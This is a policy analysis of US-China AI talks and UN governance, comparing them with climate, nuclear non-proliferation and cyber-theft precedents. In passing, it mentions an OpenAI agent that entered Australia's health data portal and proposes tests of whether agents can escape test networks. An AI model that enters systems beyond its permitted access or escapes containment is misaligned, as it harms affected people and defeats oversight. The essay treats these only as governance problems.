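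By November, the number of founding countries had grown to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). It is unclear whether the organisation legally exists yet. Klerk gives 26 November 2026 both as the date the agreement takes effect and as the date of the Russian decree accepting it, and may have confused the two.

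### What Washington rejects and what it joins

Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in front of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, adding "we won't allow that to happen". He was repeating a policy more than a year old. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed letting international bodies write frameworks for governing AI. The State Department official in that report still saw some use in coordinating on actual harms, which leaves room for something like the incident channel.

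In New Delhi, Kratsios gave the fullest argument for the policy. He said AI rules must be local because people's needs differ from place to place. He argued that rules focused on speculative risks protect large companies from competitors and keep developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control of AI could become a tool of tyranny.

These are reasonable worries about a world regulator that could restrict what people build, but they apply much less to an advisory panel. The Australian breach also showed that local rules have limits. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the same leaders in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

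The United States does form groups of its own. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU. At the partnership's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. In November ten countries, including India, Japan and Britain, agreed on a framework for protecting sensitive technology, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports.

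China belongs to none of these arrangements. Washington seems to object less to acting with many countries than to forums where China has a vote or where members could write rules for American companies. Some other governments don't accept that they must choose between the two powers. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July.

### The network of testing institutes

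The Biden administration wanted countries to test advanced models in similar ways. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member. The network continued after the change of president, but in December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

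China has organised a parallel effort. The Chinese association that launched around the time of the Paris summit gives foreign institutes a counterpart in China. In July 2026, at a UN technology summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources. If both efforts succeed, there may be two sets of tests for the same dangers, and a model could pass one set and fail the other.

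### The two countries' record

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Under Biden** | | |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined the call to action | Joined |
| AI summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| General Assembly, March 2024 | Led the resolution | Co-sponsored |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Joined the statement | Did not join |
| General Assembly, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led the resolution |
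| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the blueprint | Did not endorse |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | Hosted the first meeting | Not a member |
| **Under Trump** | | |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| General Assembly, terms of the UN panel, August 2025 | Did not ask for a vote | Did not ask for a vote |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
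| General Assembly, appointment of experts, February 2026 | Voted against | Almost certainly voted for |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Spoke through an adviser | Spoke through an ambassador |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Outside | Founded it |
| G20 Carolina Principles, by September 2026 | Signed | Signed |

US participation has changed more than China's. The Biden administration took part in all seven events listed for its term, while China stayed out of three. Under Trump, the United States refused or stayed out of four of the eight listed, and China stayed out of only one. The totals depend on which forums one counts, and each country naturally supports the bodies it created.

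Biden's officials didn't want the UN to run AI governance either. Geopolitechs notes that at the 2024 talks in Geneva they seemed wary even of words such as "rules" and "standards". They still joined weak forums, where they could gather allies and influence the text. Trump's officials see less value in joining and worry more that a weak body will become a strong one, though they have made exceptions for texts about growth, as in New Delhi.

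China's record looks more cooperative, but these forums have rarely asked it to do anything difficult. The UN panel can't inspect Chinese laboratories, and the Paris and New Delhi declarations did not require China to release information about its models. China refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which was more specific about nuclear decisions.

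## Whether bilateral talks strengthen or bypass multilateral governance

An agreement between two governments can relate to wider agreements in three ways. It can contribute to one, if a larger group takes up what the two have settled. It can replace one, if the two settle a subject privately and then neglect or block it in the larger group. Or it can coexist with one, if the agreements cover different subjects and have little effect on each other.

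If the US and China agree on what counts as an AI incident, their talks could relate to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in three ways. The talks would feed into the Dialogue if its participants then debated, changed and adopted the definition. They would replace it if the two governments told the other participants that the matter was closed. They would run alongside it if participants spent their time on training for officials in poorer countries.

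| Relation | What would count as evidence | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Wording moves from the bilateral text to the wider one, and other states can change it | Both texts copy an older source |
| Replacing | Either power does less in the wider forum on the same subject after the bilateral deal | A new government disliked the forum anyway |
| Running alongside | Both levels stay active on different subjects | Not enough time has passed to see an effect |

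The order of events matters most in judging whether bilateral talks lead governments to bypass multilateral governance. If a government turned against a UN process before the talks began, the talks can't be the reason.

### The case that two-party talks help everyone

People who see the talks as a complement to wider governance rely on roughly this argument:

1. Very few states have the most capable AI systems, so an agreement without those states would miss most of the danger.
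2. Two governments can settle a question faster than nearly 200.
3. Once the leading states agree, others join, because the hardest dispute is over.
4. So US-China talks are the quickest way to a wider agreement.

In the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, cautiously favoured "interlocking" levels of governance, with the United States and China at the front because they have the most to gain and lose. Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also wants them to lay the foundation for others. Xu Yanzi, a researcher at a Washington think tank, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua made a similar case after the first official meeting. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024), they wrote that the two countries could lead the way towards a framework that benefits everyone, provided scientists and companies took part.

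UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the United States and China to talk before they announced their dialogue, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. His support matters because the UN would lose most if the two governments bypassed it. But he has also said that a handful of countries must not govern AI, so he wants the two to talk without deciding for everyone else.

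The argument is strongest on capability. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in CNA's *US-China AI race* that American and Chinese companies are so far ahead in developing models that "it's not even close". The argument is weaker for the use of AI, because Washington and Beijing could agree on what their companies may publish but could not control what a criminal in a third country does with an open-weight model that is already public.

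The record gives little support to the claim that bilateral talks are faster. After American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, 28 months passed before their next AI talks, in New York. In that time, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, settled the terms, appointed the panel's 40 experts and held the first dialogue. Large groups can also act quickly in an emergency. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, helped by guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already prepared. Two governments are faster only when both want an agreement, as the United States and China did with the incident channel.

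The claim that others will join is the hardest to judge in the abstract but the best suited to testing against past cases.

### The case that two-party talks shut others out

The opposing argument doesn't need all of its premises, because each describes a separate way the talks could do harm:

1. The two powers set rules that other states must live with but had no part in making.
2. They give up other states' interests to get what they want from each other.
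3. They draw attention and senior officials away from the UN.
4. They stop at whatever suits them both, even if others need more.

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, makes this case most directly. It calls the incident channel "a duopoly's switchboard" that may reduce miscalculation between the two powers but does nothing to include anyone else. In a European version of the argument, The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down and that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation".

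Days before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Tribune, the leaders wanted mandatory testing with outside review, common standards and a system for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the UN to consider a body, similar to the IAEA, that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories weren't necessarily against bilateral talks, but the bilateral agenda includes little of what they wanted.

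Edelman heard the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in the corridors in Geneva and called it powerful, but he doubts it would work, partly because no state has a monopoly on AI.

The strength of the bypass argument depends on what the talks cover. The incident channel sets no rules for third countries, but a joint US-China testing standard would affect nearly all of them, because their people use American and Chinese models and a country of five million can't ask for a different version. Without such a standard, though, that country would still receive whatever the companies and their home governments chose, so the talks would change who writes the rules more than whether small countries have a say.

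There is no public sign that either power has traded away another country's interests in the AI talks, though it could happen quietly. For example, if the two agreed to report only incidents that affected each other, a third country such as Australia would gain nothing from the channel.

The worry that the United States and China will settle for too little has the most evidence behind it. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", The Tribune reports. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that any "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But The Tribune points out that the two powers compete for markets, which limits how far they can collude and gives countries such as India some leverage.

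### Climate: from Beijing in 2014 to Paris in 2015

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Thirteen months later, nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

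The clearest link between the US-China climate talks and the UN negotiations is a phrase that Obama and Xi agreed on. The UN's 1992 climate convention gave states "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in practice meant that only rich countries had to meet emissions targets. Obama and Xi added the words "in light of different national circumstances". China could accept this because it kept the old principle, and the United States could because circumstances change as countries grow richer. A UN climate conference used the new words a month later, and they appear almost word for word in the Paris Agreement.

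The two governments also helped bring the agreement into force. At least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions had to join before it could take effect. The United States and China, which accounted for about 38 per cent, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement took effect two months later.

The joint climate announcement by Obama and Xi is good evidence that bilateral talks can feed a wider agreement. The two countries removed a dispute that had blocked the UN negotiations, but they didn't create the Paris Agreement. UN members had decided in 2013 that each country would propose its own contribution, and had already set a deadline for the Paris conference. The EU had agreed on its own 2030 target three weeks before the announcement. Other states could also still add to the result. At the conference, small island states won a reference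 to limiting warming to 1.5°C, which the announcement had not contained.

The 2009 Copenhagen climate summit went worse. In the final hours, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled a text among themselves and presented it to the other countries. Several objected to how it was negotiated, and the conference only "took note" of it. Many of its ideas entered UN decisions a year later, but the contrast suggests that leaders' agreements do better when other countries have time to work on them.

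The Paris Agreement has also shown how much can depend on one of the leaders. Trump has withdrawn the United States from it twice.

### Non-proliferation: two drafters and a committee

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual example of two rivals drafting an international rule. Chris Meserole had a similar agreement in mind when he helped start the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of both multilateral and bilateral talks. Ireland began raising the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in the late 1950s, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement to prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union then co-chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva that included smaller countries. For years the superpowers disagreed over whether West Germany might share control of a NATO nuclear force. After the United States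 dropped that plan, the two were able to submit identical draft treaties in August 1967, with the article on inspections left blank.

The other members then changed the text. Mexico pushed for firmer promises that countries without nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear technology and that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. The draft had no end date, but the final treaty ran for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. The General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

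The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both arguments. There would have been no treaty without the superpowers' compromise, and about 190 states eventually joined. But the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to forgo them. India called this discriminatory and never signed. Non-nuclear states also wanted the treaty to protect them against nuclear attack, but got only a separate Security Council resolution. Many of them still complain that the nuclear powers have not met their disarmament commitments.

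Non-nuclear states had some influence over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the superpowers needed their signatures. A ban on acquiring nuclear weapons would have been worthless if only countries that already had them joined. The US-China AI incident channel works without other countries' signatures, so other governments have much less to bargain with.

### The G20: one sentence in seven weeks

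Obama and Xi's promise of September 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain spread to other countries faster than either treaty. Britain and China made a similar promise in October. In mid-November, G20 leaders at a summit in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that no country should "conduct or support" such theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies".

The G20 wording matches the US-China wording too closely to be a coincidence, which makes this the clearest example of bilateral talks feeding into multilateral governance. The G20 leaders made one useful change, dropping "knowingly" from Obama and Xi's promise not to "knowingly support" theft.

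It also filled a gap in the UN's work, since a UN expert group's report that July had set out norms for state behaviour in cyberspace without mentioning commercial theft. The G20 leaders welcomed the UN report in the same paragraph as the new promise, so the two texts supported each other.

Moving the promise to the G20 didn't make it stronger, though. The G20 added no definition of "intent", no procedure for complaints and no way to check whether countries complied. When Chinese compliance with the original promise weakened, G20 members had no better means of enforcing their version. Most countries are outside the G20 and had no part in writing that version.

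### The UN votes on AI in nuclear command

Only one case so far directly tests whether US-China talks on AI strengthen or bypass multilateral governance. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, Mexico proposed a resolution on the same subject in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

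In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima commitment and urged other countries to make similar ones. Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, which would include early-warning systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and, where national security allowed, to tell relevant forums how they were carrying them out.

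The Assembly adopted this text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China abstained. If their bilateral commitment had led to a wider one, as the complement argument implies, the United States and China should have both supported the text.

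*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore think tank RSIS, collects countries' explanations of their votes. The United States, Britain and France said that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems. Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states. Pakistan, which also abstained, wanted a text that covered more risks and recognised that nuclear states manage their systems differently.

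The American objection has merit, since AI might help an officer recognize a false alarm, and a country can support a narrow promise while opposing a broader one. The Russian objection is closer to what critics of bilateral talks fear, because it would make other countries wait until the nuclear powers were ready.

The United States' other votes suggest that it avoided a multilateral promise because its president changed, rather than because the bilateral promise gave it an excuse. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), the arms control specialist Michael Klare reports that the United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in December 2024 and against a similar one in November 2025. The Lima commitment was in place for both votes, but the president had changed between them. In 2025 the American delegation said the resolution could lead to "centralized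 control over a critical technology", an objection to the UN's role that has nothing to do with China.

UN talks on military AI went ahead despite American opposition. The First Committee approved the 2025 resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 5, and UN members met in Geneva for three days of talks in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

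The idea of human control has kept spreading since. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This is very close to the Lima wording, although India, a nuclear-armed country, had abstained on the resolution ten months earlier. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that in early December the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, meeting without the nuclear powers, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

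None of this proves that Lima caused the spread. Britain, France and the United States had promised human control in 2022, the Assembly also cited the British and French position, and countries that want to ban nuclear weapons had little need for Biden and Xi's example. At most, Lima gave Mexico a sentence that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily disown. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

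### What carries over when companies own the technology

The past cases differ from AI, and from each other, in who controlled the thing that governments were making promises about.

| Case | Who had to act | Could other states change the text? | What other states gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Governments, by regulating companies | Yes | A say in the goals, and promises of finance |
| Non-proliferation | Governments | Yes, after the superpowers had drafted it | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise on disarmament |
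| Commercial hacking | Governments | Slightly | The same promise from China and others |
| AI in nuclear command | Governments | Yes, but the nuclear states did not support the result | No new commitment from the two powers |
| AI incident channel | Companies first, then governments | No | Nothing directly |

Promises about what governments do themselves should carry over best from bilateral talks to multilateral agreements. A president who promises human control of nuclear weapons can order the armed forces to maintain it, and other nuclear-armed states can make the same promise without consulting a company.

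Most frontier models belong to companies, which makes them more like power stations than missiles. Obama could offer an emissions target because American law gave him some power over polluters, although the Supreme Court suspended his main rule for power stations before the Paris Agreement took effect. The US government has less power over AI developers than the Chinese government does, so China could carry out the same joint promise more easily. A third country that joined would have the least to offer, since it may have no frontier developer to regulate.

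The comparison with non-proliferation is weakest on who controls the technology. In 1967 two governments could speak for nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, but today Bessent can't commit OpenAI to anything it hasn't agreed to do. Edelman says an "intergovernmental" process at the UN usually means that companies and civil society are not invited. Companies and researchers can take part in the Global Dialogue, however, which gives it one advantage over the talks between Bessent and He Lifeng.

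Other countries also need a reason to accept common AI safety rules. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, but on AI the United States and China make competing offers. The United States began a programme called AI SPARK in July 2026 to help Southeast Asian governments pay for and use American AI, according to CNA. China presents its new organisation in Shanghai as a way for developing countries to build their own AI abilities. A government may get a better deal by negotiating with both, but neither offer requires it to accept common safety rules, so the competition does little to produce them.

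Obama and Xi's climate announcement was useful because it came ahead of a conference with a deadline, in Paris in 2015. The nearest equivalent for AI is the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, which is supposed to reach "common understandings". American hostility to the forum makes it a much less promising place to take a US-China text than Paris was.

### What the two governments say and what they do

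On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Without saying yes or no, Guo replied that China supports the UN as the "main channel" and is willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", which he called a pathway towards "AI for good and for all" (Xinhua). Beijing thus presents the bilateral talks as a supplement to the UN.

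China's conduct fits its stated support for the UN better on development than on weapons. It works through the UN on training and infrastructure for poorer countries, but it abstained when the General Assembly tried to extend the principle China had accepted in Lima. Geopolitechs notes that China also wants AI rules to rest on "broad consensus" rather than the wishes of a few countries. That is hard to square with negotiating definitions with the United States alone, and the organisation in Shanghai is also outside the UN. These facts don't make China's position insincere, because a government can prefer the UN for general principles and a private channel for emergencies. The position will be tested if Beijing has to choose between keeping a bilateral text private and letting the UN amend it.

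American officials make no such claim for the UN. In May 2026 Trump told Fox News that other nations were in the AI race "but mostly it is the two of us", and Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers" were going to start talking. Washington's votes against UN work on AI are more consistent with these statements than China's abstention is with Guo's.

The United States voted against three UN measures on AI before Trump and Xi agreed to their dialogue in May 2026. These were the military AI resolution in November 2025, the resolution on nuclear command in December and the appointment of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026. This order suggests that the talks have not so far replaced UN work that the United States would otherwise have done. They might still make it easier to stay away, since an American official could tell other governments that Washington is already discussing AI with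 the one country that matters, though none is known to have said this.

The UN is also divided over AI governance, as a vote in late November 2026 shows. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI for development that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Norway, among others. Speaking for the EU, Ireland objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that the draft calls for preventing a few states and corporations from monopolising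 AI, and counts 42 abstentions, not 47. Neither report gives China's vote.

Several governments whose leaders had signed the September call for stronger global rules thus opposed this text two months later. They had procedural reasons, but the vote makes it hard to blame the UN's slow progress on Washington and Beijing alone. Zambia abstained because, it said, poorer countries had no guaranteed money to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Cuba, which spoke in favour of the draft, wanted developing countries to have a real role in setting AI rules. A US-China promise to respect the UN won't give them that role if they can't afford to attend.

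### Ways to connect the two levels

The two governments could publish a short note after each round of talks, listing any agreed definitions and the number of incident notices exchanged, and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York. They would have to report work on nuclear weapons elsewhere, because the Dialogue is not allowed to cover military AI, but the 2025 resolution already invites nuclear-armed states to inform relevant forums. Unofficial talks offer a small precedent. In the summer of 2026, Edelman and Xiao Qian appeared together at a UN conference in Geneva to explain the work of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue.

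One objection to reporting bilateral talks to a multilateral forum is that officials will say less if they expect an audience. Edelman and Xiao could describe their work freely because neither was negotiating for a government. The Trump administration is also unlikely to report to a forum that it considers an overreach. It might accept the G20, where it has signed a text on emerging technologies and where the 2015 US-China promise on hacking reached more countries. But reporting to the G20 would inform only the larger economies, which are the least likely to be left out anyway.

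The leaders who signed the September call want governments to report serious AI incidents to one another. Extending the US-China incident channel to other states would be one way to do this, but separate lines between every pair of countries would soon become unmanageable. If the 20 countries represented in the call joined the United States and China, the 22 countries would need 231 lines (22 × 21 ÷ 2), compared with 22 if each had a line to one central office.

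The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents suggests a simpler rule. A country where an accident happens must notify the states it may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. A similar rule for AI would have required Washington to warn Australia about the OpenAI agent in Australia's health data portal once Washington knew about it. Washington would not have had to tell everyone else how the agent got in.

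The main objection to adding governments to the channel is secrecy. An American official writing to one Chinese office can judge what Beijing already knows, but one writing to 21 governments will have to consider which is most likely to leak, and may leave out the technical details that make the notice useful. The rule for affected states reduces this problem, but it is hard to apply quickly. Unlike a nuclear accident, an AI agent leaves no radioactive cloud to track, so on the first day nobody may know which countries it has entered. It also seems sensible to find out whether two governments can run the channel before adding 20 more, although each year of waiting makes it more likely that the others will have to accept a finished design.

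American and Chinese testers could develop a shared technical standard for something narrow, such as checking whether an agent can get out of a test network. They would publish a draft, let institutes in other countries try it and suggest changes, and then send it to an international standards body. Developers could take part from the start, which matters when they own the systems. The process would not require a vote in the UN General Assembly. Singapore would be a natural host because it belongs to the network of testing institutes that the United States founded and has brought Chinese researchers into a joint scientific text.

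This is probably the easiest of the three to begin, and also the most open to the charge that the two powers are writing everyone else's rules. Whoever writes the first draft of a standard usually shapes the final one. Once the largest American and Chinese developers had built their testing around a method, changing it at the request of a country such as Kenya would cost all of them money, and Kenya would need its own engineers and computing power just to show that the change was necessary. Letting other countries comment on the draft does little for those that can't run the test.
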